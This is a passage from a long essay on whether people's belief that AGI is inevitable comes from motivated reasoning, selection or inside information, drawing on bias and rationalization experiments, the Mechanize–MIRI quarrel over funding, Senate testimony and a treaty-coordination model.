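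Practising lawyers also predict outcomes that favour the side they work for. But as Spamann (2024) notes, real lawyers have some choice of side and may take the cases they already believe in. Random assignment rules out this explanation, so the students' results are more informative than the lawyers'. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes another such experiment, in which people read the evidence in an assigned role and then gave their own verdicts, which tended to favour that role.

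In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) looked for the same effect in professionals whose job is to be impartial. They asked 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms to judge five sets of accounts that the rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The company's auditors approved 29% of the accounts and the investor's auditors 21%. The auditors had reason to be careful, since they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice. But the clients were imaginary, and the difference in the auditors' own valuations, a second measure, was not statistically significant.

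Their next experiment separated the effect of money from the effect of role. It put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth. A panel of eight professors of accounting and finance had valued it at $14 million, and any agent who came within $3 million of that figure earned a bonus. The sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. When asked, the buyers' agents said they thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' valuation.

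Some of these agents received a flat fee, some a payment that rose with their client's gains, and some only a small sum and the hope of more business from the client. The pay scheme made no significant difference to what they privately believed. Moore and colleagues then repeated the experiment, paying every agent a flat fee and varying how well the agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them in near silence, and some chatted with them for a few minutes first. The bias reappeared, and closeness to the client did not significantly change it.

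The study had only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. A few dollars for an hour's work is also a poor stand-in for shares in an AI company. But the agents on a flat fee favoured their clients even though they gained nothing by it. If the result carries over to AI, which is an inference, an ordinary salaried job on either side of the argument could bias a person's verdict, even without a large financial stake.

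### Mortgage traders and their own homes

In laboratory experiments, the stakes are small and the roles last an hour. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Cheng, Raina and Xiong studied people whose careers depended on a belief that turned out to be disastrously wrong. Before the crash of 2007–2009, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. Many people later assumed that the bankers knew house prices would collapse. Cheng and colleagues reasoned that bankers who expected a collapse would at least have avoided buying more property for themselves.

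They took 400 mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the attendance list of an industry conference in early 2006. They used public records to trace the homes each manager had bought and sold. They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

In 2005, near the top of the market, the insiders bought about 12 second or more expensive homes for every 100 homeowners in their group, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and existing second homes, only the gap between insiders and analysts was statistically significant. Each person's home trading from 2000 to 2010 was also compared with keeping the homes they had at the start, and on this measure the insiders did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts.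 Insiders who worked for issuers of the securities did 6 points worse than those who worked for investors.

These managers apparently believed in the market they were helping to inflate, but that doesn't show that their bonuses caused the belief. Cheng and colleagues point out that their tests cannot show why the managers were unaware of the bubble, and that someone who weighed all the available information rationally might have missed it too. They also could not see whether the managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against housing shares. The study is better evidence against the claim that the managers knew about the bubble than it is for motivated reasoning.

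None of this research includes an equivalent study of the AI industry. The obvious test, whether AI employees who call a pause impossible keep their company shares, would be misleading. A pause would presumably lower the value of those shares, but loyalty also affects whether people keep their employer's shares. Cheng and colleagues avoided this measure for bankers for that reason. Private bets on whether a particular bill will pass would be more informative.

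### If AGI is coming anyway

People who build AI have a particular reason to find the inevitability claim attractive. Someone who thinks AGI might kill everyone and helps build it has a heavy moral burden. That burden seems to disappear if somebody else would build it just as soon and just as dangerously, because refusing to help would save nobody.

The excuse works only if AGI is almost certain to be built whatever the company does. Suppose, with invented figures, that AGI has a 20% chance of killing all 8 billion people if anyone builds it, and that one company's withdrawal would lower the chance of anyone building it by 1 percentage point. The company's participation then adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of extinction, or 16 million expected deaths. If withdrawal lowered the chance of AGI being built by only one in a million, participation would still add 1,600 expected deaths. The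 calculation leaves out any benefits of AI and any chance that a careful company makes the technology safer. Still, "AGI is very likely whatever we do" is much less comforting than "AGI is certain whatever we do", so wishful thinking might push a builder's estimate up those last few percentage points.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, once warned that AI "is far more dangerous than nukes". In June 2025 he said that he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He could then be either a spectator or a participant, he said, and he preferred to participate. He thought the result would most likely be good, but added that he would like to be alive to see it even if it weren't.

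Musk says he concluded that AI was unstoppable before he joined in developing it. If so, the belief led him to take a stake in AI, rather than the other way round. But people can easily misremember the order of such events, and he already had a company to defend when he gave this explanation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they quote Musk's remarks and imagine an OpenAI researcher who sees the danger. If the researcher resigns, OpenAI will probably destroy the world anyway, and if OpenAI shuts down, Google will do it. If the researcher stays, they earn a six- or seven-figure salary and perhaps gain a share of fame and power. In this scenario, each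 person's incentives push them towards an outcome that kills everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this explanation is partly right, and say that some people at AI companies openly reason this way, but they think it overstates the role of incentives. Inventors have often harmed themselves even when no rival was forcing them to hurry. The Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded, and Thomas Midgley poisoned himself with the lead he insisted was safe.

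Yudkowsky and Soares propose several other causes. One is that people in the field have grown used to extreme risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, while bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Founders also tend to become attached to an idea that seems to make the hard problem easy. Some people who talk about the end of the world may not feel what they are saying, so it doesn't trouble them as a sick relative would. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that the people who understood the threat in 2015 didn't start AI companies, which left the field to those who had found a way to reassure themselves.

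Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers now often justify their work by arguing that China would otherwise build superintelligence first, but that nobody gave this reason when OpenAI began. A reason that appears only after a decision cannot have caused it. It may still be a good reason, and competition with China may be more serious now than it was then. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are guessing at other people's motives, and they may be biased because those people are their opponents.

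### The quarrel over Mechanize and MIRI

In November 2025 the founders of Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an attack on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They complained that the book relies on parables instead of evidence, that its theory makes no predictions anyone can test before superintelligence arrives, and that its methods are closer to theology than to science. A reader copied the essay to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, where much of the argument in the comments was about whose beliefs were influenced by their pay.

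One commenter found the essay's arguments reasonable but struggled to read them as honest, because Mechanize exists to automate all valuable work. The commenter would have taken the same arguments more seriously from philosophers or researchers who weren't running such a company. The commenter later grouped companies that want to accelerate AI with tobacco companies and government propaganda.

A second commenter answered that the logic "cuts both ways". By this commenter's figures, MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. The commenter argued that if the two men announced that the risk of extinction was very low, donors would stop giving and both would lose their jobs. Their skills would be hard to use elsewhere, whereas Mechanize's founders could move from making AI more capable to making it safer. The commenter didn't believe money had corrupted either side, and made the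 comparison to show how easily people make this accusation against those they disagree with.

Others disputed the comparison. A former MIRI intern who had earned close to Soares's salary didn't consider it high by industry standards. A researcher on OpenAI's risk team might start at $310,000 to $460,000 plus a large grant of shares. Soares had been a software engineer at Microsoft and Google and could presumably return to such work. If Mechanize succeeded, Barnett would probably become a billionaire. A sceptic replied that $235,000 is still a high salary for a charity, and that only people who could get a job at an AI company give anything up by working for MIRI.

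A possible fortune may motivate people less than its size suggests. One commenter pointed out that economists often assume welfare rises with the logarithm of what a person spends. On that assumption, a 1% chance of spending 100 times as much is worth 0.01 × ln 100, or about 0.05, while a guarantee of spending twice as much is worth ln 2, or about 0.69. A secure and generous salary could therefore be a stronger incentive than a long shot at a billion dollars. This may be less true of start-up founders, who have already shown an unusual willingness to take long shots.

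Barnett thought it very unlikely that money had influenced Yudkowsky, who could find another job at $600,000 if he looked. He conceded that the charge was more plausible in his own case, since he stood to gain far more. But he had been posting sceptical comments about AI risk and pause proposals since at least 2023, and as far as he remembered, he had no plan to start a company until very shortly before he did. If he were only after money, he could have kept quiet, or founded a company that called itself safety-minded and built more capable AI anyway. He thought friends and colleagues influence people's opinions on such matters far more than money does.

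Another commenter replied that most of this was a defence against a charge of lying. People who are deceiving themselves want to keep a coherent story about who they are, and may give up a lot to keep it, so the fact that Barnett's essays don't make him richer is weak evidence that he reasons without bias. But if statements that benefit Barnett and statements that harm him are both treated as signs of self-deception, nothing he could say would be evidence against the charge.

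Several people in the thread believed that a donor had funded Yudkowsky's high salary so that he could afford to announce that AI wasn't dangerous after all. Yudkowsky corrected them, saying that he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, which had risen in value and hadn't come through MIRI. As he understood it, part of the purpose was to give him enough savings, after years of modest pay, to feel freer to speak his mind or change it. He said he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told its main funder, who had been paying for work to make AI more capable as fast as possible, that making AI safe might be a problem in its own right. In the early 2020s he announced that technical safety research would not be finished in time, and MIRI largely switched to warning the public. He expected that he could change course a third time and keep a job.

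The gift is an unusual attempt to remove a financial motive. It protects Yudkowsky from poverty if he changes his mind, but it cannot protect his standing among people who admire him for his warnings. His two changes of course show that he has been willing to contradict what a funder was paying for. But both made him more worried about AI, so they don't show what would happen if he became less worried.

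Nearly all of this quarrel concerned how dangerous AI is rather than whether anyone can stop it. As a company that automates work, Mechanize has an interest in people believing that AI is both safe and unstoppable. Campaigners have the more awkward task of arguing that the danger is great but not so far advanced that a donation would be wasted. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, its first such appeal in six years, MIRI (2025) asked for $6 million to fund its efforts to raise the level of public debate, which it hoped would "help the world chart a viable path forward". If its staff concluded that no such path existed, they would have trouble justifying another appeal for this work.

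### Selection, inside information and motive

To take invented figures, suppose a survey found that 60% of AI company employees thought AI could not be stopped, compared with 30% of similar people elsewhere. Most people who heard this would probably suspect motivated reasoning.

A selection effect could produce the same gap without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 300 of 1,000 engineers think AI is unstoppable. If 7% of them join an AI company, but only 2% of the other 700 do, perhaps because they would rather help to stop AI, the companies gain 21 recruits from the first group and 14 from the second. Then 60% of the recruits think AI is unstoppable, compared with 30% of all the engineers. Resignations could widen the gap further if employees who come to think a pause is possible leave to campaign for one.

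Employees might also know something that outsiders don't, because they see unreleased systems and hear what rival companies are planning. This could justify a different verdict, although people in a laboratory learn more about how fast AI is improving than about what parliaments will do. An engineer who learns that AGI is a year away has learned that a treaty must come quickly, but may know no more than anybody else about whether governments can agree on one. Being close to the relevant information also doesn't guarantee good judgement, since the mortgage managers had that advantage and still bought houses at the wrong time.

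The third possibility is motivated reasoning, in which the job gives people a reason to want a certain answer and their judgement drifts towards it. The three explanations predict different things, at least in their pure forms.

| What one could observe | If selection explains the gap | If inside information does | If motive does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views before taking the job | Already different from those of people who never join | Much the same | Much the same |
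| Views after taking it | Little change | Change after learning something new | Change without any new information |
| Effect of publishing what the company knew | Gap with outsiders remains | Gap with outsiders shrinks | Gap with outsiders remains |
| Colleagues with equal access but unequal stakes | No difference | No difference | Possibly firmer views among those with more to lose |
| Views some years after leaving | Little change | New view lasts | New view may fade |

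Dated statements are the easiest of these to collect, because many people in the AI debate have been arguing online for a decade. Barnett's record shows both the value and the limits of the method. He was publicly sceptical about pauses before Mechanize existed, which favours selection as the explanation. But after Mechanize published its case for inevitability, a critic found an older comment in which Barnett called it "somewhat likely" and "very bad" that humans would gradually cede control to AI. He put the probability at no more than 50%, mainly because people could use AI to foresee the outcome and take steps to avoid it. The critic asked what had become of this reason for thinking that humanity had a choice.

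Barnett replied that he had chosen his words badly. He said he objected to AI seizing power violently but much less to people handing it over peacefully, and he cited another comment from 2023 that made this distinction. He acknowledged that his views had changed on several questions, though less than the critic supposed. His reply mostly addressed whether an AI takeover would be bad, and hardly addressed whether people could prevent it. The record is therefore good evidence that he opposed a pause before the company existed, but weaker evidence that he already believed in inevitability by then.

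Even a perfect record would leave some doubt, because people rarely change jobs at random, and a change of mind may begin before the job and lead to it. A researcher would learn more from accidents, such as a hiring freeze that makes a company withdraw some of its job offers. Those who lost their offers would have been as willing to join as those who kept them, so if the two groups' verdicts then diverged, the reason couldn't be selection, but it could be inside information. To separate the effect of inside information from that of motive, the researcher might compare employees in the same team before and after a sudden jump in the value of shares that only some of them owned.

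If that comparison found no difference, the result would be hard to interpret. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, the role biased people but the pay scheme made no detectable difference, so employees with and without shares might be equally biased.

Employers may also filter what their staff publish. One of the forum commenters gave the example of a well-known 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, a model made by Microsoft's partner OpenAI. The commenter doubted that Microsoft would have published a staff report dismissing the same abilities as mere tricks. Even if every author is sincere, such filtering would leave the public hearing mostly one side. Anonymous surveys would avoid some of it if employees trusted the anonymity.

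### Loyalty and reputation

Barnett's argument that peers matter more than money is plausible. He compared his situation to that of billionaires who campaign for higher taxes, which costs them almost nothing because one person's advocacy is so unlikely to change the law. Suppose that a pause would wipe out an engineer's $1 million in shares, and that the engineer's public support would raise the chance of a pause by one in a million. The expected loss from supporting it is $1. The engineer's colleagues, however, would soon hear about that support, so their reaction could matter more to the engineer than the expected loss.

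This argument is weaker for powerful people. If a chief executive with $10 billion in shares could raise the chance of a pause by one in a thousand, the expected loss would be $10 million. The argument also assumes that people's interests influence them through something like a calculation, and the agents on a flat fee had nothing to calculate. But it suggests that the stakes to look at for most observers are social.

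Group loyalty can affect even what people see. Babcock and colleagues cite a classic 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a bad-tempered football match between their universities and counted the infractions. Each group counted fewer infractions by its own team than the other group did. The students presumably hadn't chosen their universities because of how they would count fouls, which suggests that loyalty influenced the counts. Loyalty has more room to influence judgements about whether a new statement by heads of state is a step towards a treaty or an empty gesture, because that is much less clear-cut than whether a player committed a foul.

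The social consequences of an opinion about AI also depend on the place and the year. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that in 2015 anyone who seriously said that superintelligence would destroy the world met "the sort of puzzled look that many humans fear worse than death". But they suspect that some executives won attention and tens of millions of dollars by telling worried funders that AI could end the world. If they are right, warnings have sometimes brought money to people who went on to build AI, as well as to people who wanted to stop them.

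Campaigners have loyalties too. Someone who has spent years organising for a pause has probably made friends through the work, recruited volunteers and told donors that success is possible. If they decide that it isn't, they disappoint them all, and former allies may treat them as defeatist. One forum commenter wrote that Yudkowsky is seen as something of a prophet in certain circles, and counted this as a larger benefit than his salary. The Mechanize founders put their names to the opposite prediction, that AI can't be stopped, in an essay called *The future of AI is already written*. A working international ban would embarrass them regardless of its effect on their shares.

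Independent commentators, who own no shares and run no campaign, can still become known for a forecast. A writer known for realism about governments risks that reputation by announcing that a treaty looks likely, and one whose readers come for hope may lose them by saying that it's too late. None of the experiments above measured this effect of reputation, so its strength is a guess.

Many observers have conflicting personal stakes. A safety researcher at an AI company may own shares that would lose value in a pause, and have friends who would admire them for supporting one. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, wants the world to build the ability to restrain AI, and his colleague Drake Thomas signed the open letter on pacing its development. Someone who knew only where they worked would probably have predicted the opposite. A prediction based only on their friends might have been correct but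 mistaken about why they hold these views.

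## How people come to accept what they think is certain

Psychologists sometimes use "rationalization" to mean judging an outcome more acceptable because one thinks it is going to happen. This is the reverse of wishful thinking, in which people think an outcome more likely because they want it. If rationalization affects opinions about AI, people who become convinced that AGI can't be stopped may come to dislike it less.

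### An election and a tuition bill

For *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Kay, Jimenez and Jost questioned 288 people in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. Each person first read a forecast from a supposed team of experts who had predicted the last four elections to within 1%. The five versions ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable they would find each man's victory.

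Republicans rated both Bush and Gore more highly the better each candidate's chances looked. Democrats liked Gore less when he seemed to be losing, but the increase in their liking for Bush when he seemed to be winning fell just short of statistical significance. People who supported neither party showed no effect. In the title, "sour grapes" are things people belittle because they can't have them, and "sweet lemons" are things they learn to like because they can't avoid them.

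People can also learn from a forecast of votes what other voters think, so the partisans might simply have been going along with other voters. To rule this out, Kay and colleagues gave 203 Stanford students an estimate from the university's trustees of the chance that tuition fees would change. The estimate was 20%, 50% or 80%, and the change was a large or small rise or cut. The students found a large rise less objectionable as it became more likely, and a large cut less attractive as it became less likely. Likelihood had no such effect on their views of small changes. The students still always preferred a cut to a rise.

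The participants may not have fully believed the estimates. A separate group of 183 students read the same notices and rated how likely the tuition change was on a nine-point scale. Their average rating was 4.26 for the 20% version, 4.63 for the 50% version and 6.00 for the 80% version. Earlier researchers had looked for rationalization and found none. Kay and colleagues think this is because those researchers asked students about dull events, such as higher prices for sports tickets. That explanation is convenient for them, but the difference between their results for large and small tuition changes supports it.

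### Certain and nearly certain restrictions

Other experiments had found the opposite reaction. In one from 1966, people wanted a record more after learning they could not choose it as a gift. Psychologists use the term reactance for this tendency to value a freedom more, and resist harder, when it is threatened but not yet lost.

*Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposed that whether people rationalize a restriction or resist it depends on how certain it is. The researchers told 76 undergraduates that experts say lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

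Compared with students who read only the experts' view, those who thought the law was certain liked it more and those who thought it was probable liked it less. Both effects came from students who drove often. The wording made no detectable difference among those who seldom drove.

The students may have reasonably inferred that a law sure to pass was more likely to be good, since it had presumably met little opposition. To test this, Laurin and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they gave 258 Americans information about a ban on using a phone while driving, set either in the United States or in India. If people were only inferring the law's quality, the country should not have mattered.

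When the American ban was certain, people said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them than it did to people who read about a certain ban in India. When the American ban had even a "quite small" chance of failing, using a phone mattered more to them than to people who read about the same ban in India. A "reasonable" chance of failure produced about as much resistance as a small one. The large change in attitude came between a very likely ban and a certain one.

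This is hard to reconcile with the tuition experiment, in which an 80% chance of a large rise made students more accepting than a 20% chance did. Under the later theory, an uncertain rise should have provoked resistance. Perhaps people respond differently to paying more than to losing the freedom to do something. Kay and colleagues also had no group that read nothing about a change in fees, so they could not tell whether an 80% chance made students more accepting than they would have been without any announcement.

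The experiments on speed limits and phones were small, with about 25 people per group in one and 32 in the other. The speed-limit experiment had p-values of 0.04 and 0.06, just either side of the usual threshold of 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real effect.) In the phone experiment, Laurin and colleagues appear to have calculated some p-values with three degrees of freedom, but a comparison of two averages has only one. If their other figures are right, correcting this raises the p-value from 0.02 to about 0.06 when comparing an American ban that was certain to happen with no ban, and from 0.04 to about 0.10 when the ban was very likely. The comparisons between the United States and India remain below 0.05. The evidence for a sharp change at certainty is therefore suggestive but fairly thin.

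### What later studies add

Independent researchers do not seem to have published a direct replication of either experiment. Most later studies compare attitudes before and after a rule takes effect, which is a different test.

Laurin ran three of these studies herself, in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, she surveyed 29 San Franciscans the day before a ban on plastic water bottles and 50 others in the following week. The second group liked the ban more. In Ontario, she surveyed 127 smokers two days before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and another 121 two days after it. The second group played down how much they had smoked in those places before the ban. She also surveyed 621 Americans three times around Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In the days after it, people were nearly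 twice as likely to have become more positive about him as to have become more negative.

The shift appeared even among people who said they had learned nothing new about Trump, and among those who had wanted another candidate or thought he performed badly at the inauguration, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. This counts against the possibility that people simply found the new reality better than they had feared.

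Trump's presidency was already practically certain the week before his inauguration, so if certainty were enough to produce acceptance, attitudes should have changed little on the day. Laurin attributes the shift to the presidency feeling more real once it had begun. AGI does not exist yet, so even people who think it is certain may accept it less than the experiment with speed limits would suggest.

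Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, analysed 49,674 survey responses and ran six experiments with 4,629 people, publishing their plans for the experiments in advance. They found that people resisted policies more before they took effect than afterwards. Reynolds (2025), in *Unpopular policies get an easier ride once passed*, describes one experiment in which 719 people imagined a 30% tax increase on cars, alcohol or meat. Those told it was still to come were angrier at the government than those told it was already in force.

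Granulo and colleagues attribute the drop in resistance to a shift in attention. Before a rule takes effect, people think about what they will personally lose, and later they think more about what society gains. People were less angry about a ban on commuting by car when the researchers told them in advance that it would improve health, safety and the environment. This explanation doesn't require people to want to feel better about something unavoidable, so the drop in resistance may not be motivated reasoning. The experiments also didn't compare a policy that was certain with one that was nearly certain.

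In *Response to restrictive policies* (2013), Laurin, Kay and two co-authors report that people also reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when their minds were busy with something else. Outside the laboratory, acceptance is uneven. *Scoping review of public attitudes to government active travel interventions* found that support for British schemes to encourage walking and cycling sometimes rose after a scheme began, though not in every social group, and that few researchers had collected good data afterwards.

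Kay and colleagues drew partly on cognitive dissonance, the idea that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have already done. Many laboratories jointly repeated a classic dissonance experiment, in the largest attempt of its kind, but failed to replicate the result. Sleegers and colleagues (2024) discuss this failure in *When replication fails*. The experiment concerned people's own behaviour rather than events they expect, so the failure doesn't refute the findings on elections and speed limits, but it is a reason to trust them less until someone replicates them.

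### Applying this to AI

Nobody seems to have tested whether people like AGI more after reading that it is certain. In the closest experiment, Menon and Zhang varied when people were told human-level AI would arrive. Americans who read that it could come within a few years barely changed the policies they wanted, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. But people may respond differently to news that something is unavoidable than to news that it is close.

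The results on phones and speed limits may not carry over to AI, but if they do, people who dislike the prospect of AGI would start to see its good side if they believed it was certain, and would want more strongly to prevent it if they believed it was only very likely. A company that benefits from public acceptance would then have a reason to call AGI certain, even if the evidence showed only that it was very likely.

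The same inference is awkward for supporters of a pause. Laurin and colleagues do not count a restriction as absolute if it still needs approval, is hard to enforce or might be repealed. That describes any AI pause now under discussion, including Sobel's bill in the United Kingdom. Engineers and heavy users of AI might therefore resist the bill most while Parliament is debating it. If it became law and looked permanent, some of their opposition might fade.

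AI also differs from speed limits in ways that could weaken the effect. Laurin and colleagues doubted that people would rationalize something truly abhorrent, such as a government announcing that it would arrange all marriages. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone has a stronger objection than that. People can also believe something is inevitable without being content with it. The AI Futures Project, for example, thinks nobody can prevent superintelligence but still wants to delay it. Rationalization seems more plausible for people who expect to lose a job or a familiar way of life to AGI. People who don't expect AI to affect them personally might show neither reaction, like the students who seldom drove.

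### Inevitability in the US Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied claims of inevitability in six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, which included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach used thematic analysis, labelling passages by what they express and grouping the labels into themes. Industry witnesses and senators often expressed the belief that AI has tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it.

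William Dally, chief scientist at the chip maker Nvidia, said that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle" because people had published the algorithms and could send the software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared the race to build AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers.

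Dally gave a good reason why nobody can recall the software that already exists, but it is a weaker reason to think that nobody can stop more capable systems, which people have not yet built and may need far more chips to run. Leach acknowledges that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, never explicitly called AI inevitable, but finds that assumption throughout his testimony. Altman described a choice between releasing AI gradually, so that society can adapt, and building a powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once, but he did not mention the option of not building it.

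*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) makes a similar case about an essay Altman published in 2024. He began the story of AI with people learning to "melt sand" and ended it with machines that can create better machines, which makes AI look like a natural process rather than a series of decisions. But he also wrote that "human will" was needed, which people can withhold.

Leach goes further and argues that the logic of inevitability had a "direct impact" on how senators saw their role. Transcripts cannot establish this. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Blumenthal made his remark about a pause at the second hearing, whose witnesses included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who had signed an open letter calling for a pause. He may have doubted that a pause would happen because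 industry had persuaded him, or because he knew how slowly Congress works.

His remark isn't good evidence of rationalization either. He was complaining about the lack of rules, so he seems to have expected the race to continue without liking it. To find out whether inevitability claims change legislators' minds, researchers would need to know what the legislators thought before the hearings, and ideally have a comparison group who heard the same witnesses without the claims. They would also have to ask legislators separately how likely a pause is and how desirable it is, because testimony could change one answer without changing the other.

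### The loop between wanting and expecting

People's hopes and expectations tend to go together. Kay and colleagues cite one study of 39 possible future events in which ratings of probability and desirability had an average correlation of 0.54. In another, on the 1980 presidential election, the correlation between liking a candidate and expecting him to win was 0.51. Wishful thinking, rationalization, or a mixture of the two would produce such correlations. So if a survey found that people who welcome AGI also think it unstoppable, it would not show which came first.

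Experiments can test whether wishes shape expectations, or expectations shape wishes, by changing one and measuring the other. When researchers assign people to argue for one side, they change what those people want to be true and measure what they expect. Kay and colleagues did the reverse, changing how likely an outcome seemed and measuring how much people wanted it. There is some evidence for both effects, so they could reinforce each other. An engineer who reads that AGI is certain might come to like the idea, and then judge the next piece of evidence for it too favourably.

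How much expecting an outcome and liking it reinforce each other depends on the strength of both effects. Suppose that, on a common scale, each extra point of expectation adds 0.3 points of liking, and each extra point of liking adds 0.3 points of expectation. News that directly raises expectation by 10 points then adds 3 points of liking, which add 0.9 points of expectation, and so on, for a total rise in expectation of 10/(1 − 0.3 × 0.3), or about 11 points. If both effects were 0.7, the total would be nearly 20. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI, but they show that the loop adds little unless both effects are strong.

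The loop can also lead someone who wants a pause to think it less and less likely. After a treaty negotiation collapses, a supporter might decide that the treaty would have been clumsy anyway, and then stop looking for signs that governments could revive it. To others this could look much like hopelessness, although the supporter may feel quite cheerful. Reactance would break the loop, because a supporter who thinks the chance of a pause is shrinking but not gone may want a pause even more.

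### Ten states and a treaty

Expectations can also change what happens. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge was the first to assert in print that a technological singularity, a radical transformation of humanity by runaway technology, was inevitable. Fisher and Severini recount that he later gave competition as one reason, arguing that superintelligence offers so much that people would do anything to build it first. But in a stag hunt like Carlsmith's, people race only if they think their rivals will. Expectations can matter in the same way for a treaty with many members.

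Suppose ten states are considering a treaty to pause AI, and each will sign only if it expects at least six of the other nine to sign. If they are all pessimistic and expect nobody else to sign, none does, and their expectation proves correct. If the same states, wanting the same things, are all confident that the others will sign, all ten do, and their expectation again proves correct.

No outcome in between is stable. If exactly seven states signed, the other three would see seven signatures and join. If six signed, each signatory would see only five others and want to leave, while the four outsiders would see six and want to join. If all ten acted at once, those four would be the only signatories, and they would then leave too.

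A small error can therefore decide the result. If every state thinks each of the others has a 70% chance of signing, it expects 6.3 others to sign, so it signs too. If a gloomy expert persuades all ten that the chance is 60%, each expects 5.4 and refuses. The expert's pessimism matters only when expectations are already close to the threshold. Lowering the estimate from 95% to 85% would change nothing, since each state would still expect more than seven others to sign.

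Diplomats can make such a treaty less dependent on mood. If each state promises to pause only once six others have made the same promise, it risks nothing by signing early, so even a pessimist can reasonably sign. This works only if the states can check that the others keep their promises.

Some treaties, however, will fail no matter how confident the states are. If each of the ten states needs six partners, the treaty can still succeed even if three never sign, because each of the other seven can have six partners. With four holdouts, each of the remaining six can have at most five partners, so the treaty fails. If each state instead insists that all nine others sign, a single holdout is enough to make the treaty fail. Anyone who then predicts failure is right, and it would be a mistake to blame the failure on pessimism.

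Real states also differ in importance. Many governments might refuse to restrain their own AI industries unless both the United States and China signed a treaty, however many other countries did. If other governments consider American participation essential and President Trump keeps rejecting international schemes to govern AI, greater trust among those governments won't produce a treaty.

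## Apocalyptic belief

An apocalyptic belief is the expectation that the world as we know it will end, with some view of when, by what cause and what follows. Some people who follow AI expect it to bring this about. This is a much larger prediction than the one governments make when deciding whether to sign a treaty, which is about what a few other governments will do over a few years. The belief could affect what people think of any treaty, either by making them give up on stopping AI or by making them so desperate for a ban that they overrate its chances.

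Critics mostly use the comparison with religion against people who fear AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records one speaker's view that talk of doom resembles a new religion because its proponents make up a mechanism without evidence. But some of the best-known scholarship on the subject is about people who expect AI to bring paradise.

### Five dimensions of belief

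The psychologist Matthew Billet and his co-authors thought earlier researchers had asked too narrow a question, mostly whether people believed the end was near. Billet explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people who say yes mean human extinction, some mean the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others mean a comet or solar flare destroying the Earth.

For *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. They then surveyed 1,409 American adults, having registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. The sample included Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. About a third believed the world would end in their lifetime.

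The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants said how severe they thought the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), these actions included spending 10% of US GDP on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

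The questionnaire has 25 items and measures five dimensions of belief.

| Dimension | What it measures | What went with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness | How soon the end will come | Seeing the risk as more severe, and more support for extreme action |
| Human cause | Whether human actions will bring it about | Seeing the risk as more severe |
| Divine cause | Whether God or another supernatural force will bring it about | Less support for extreme action |
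| Personal control | How much influence people feel they have over it | More willingness to accept drastic measures |
| Feeling about the end | Whether it will ultimately be a good thing | More tolerance of the risk, and more support for extreme action |

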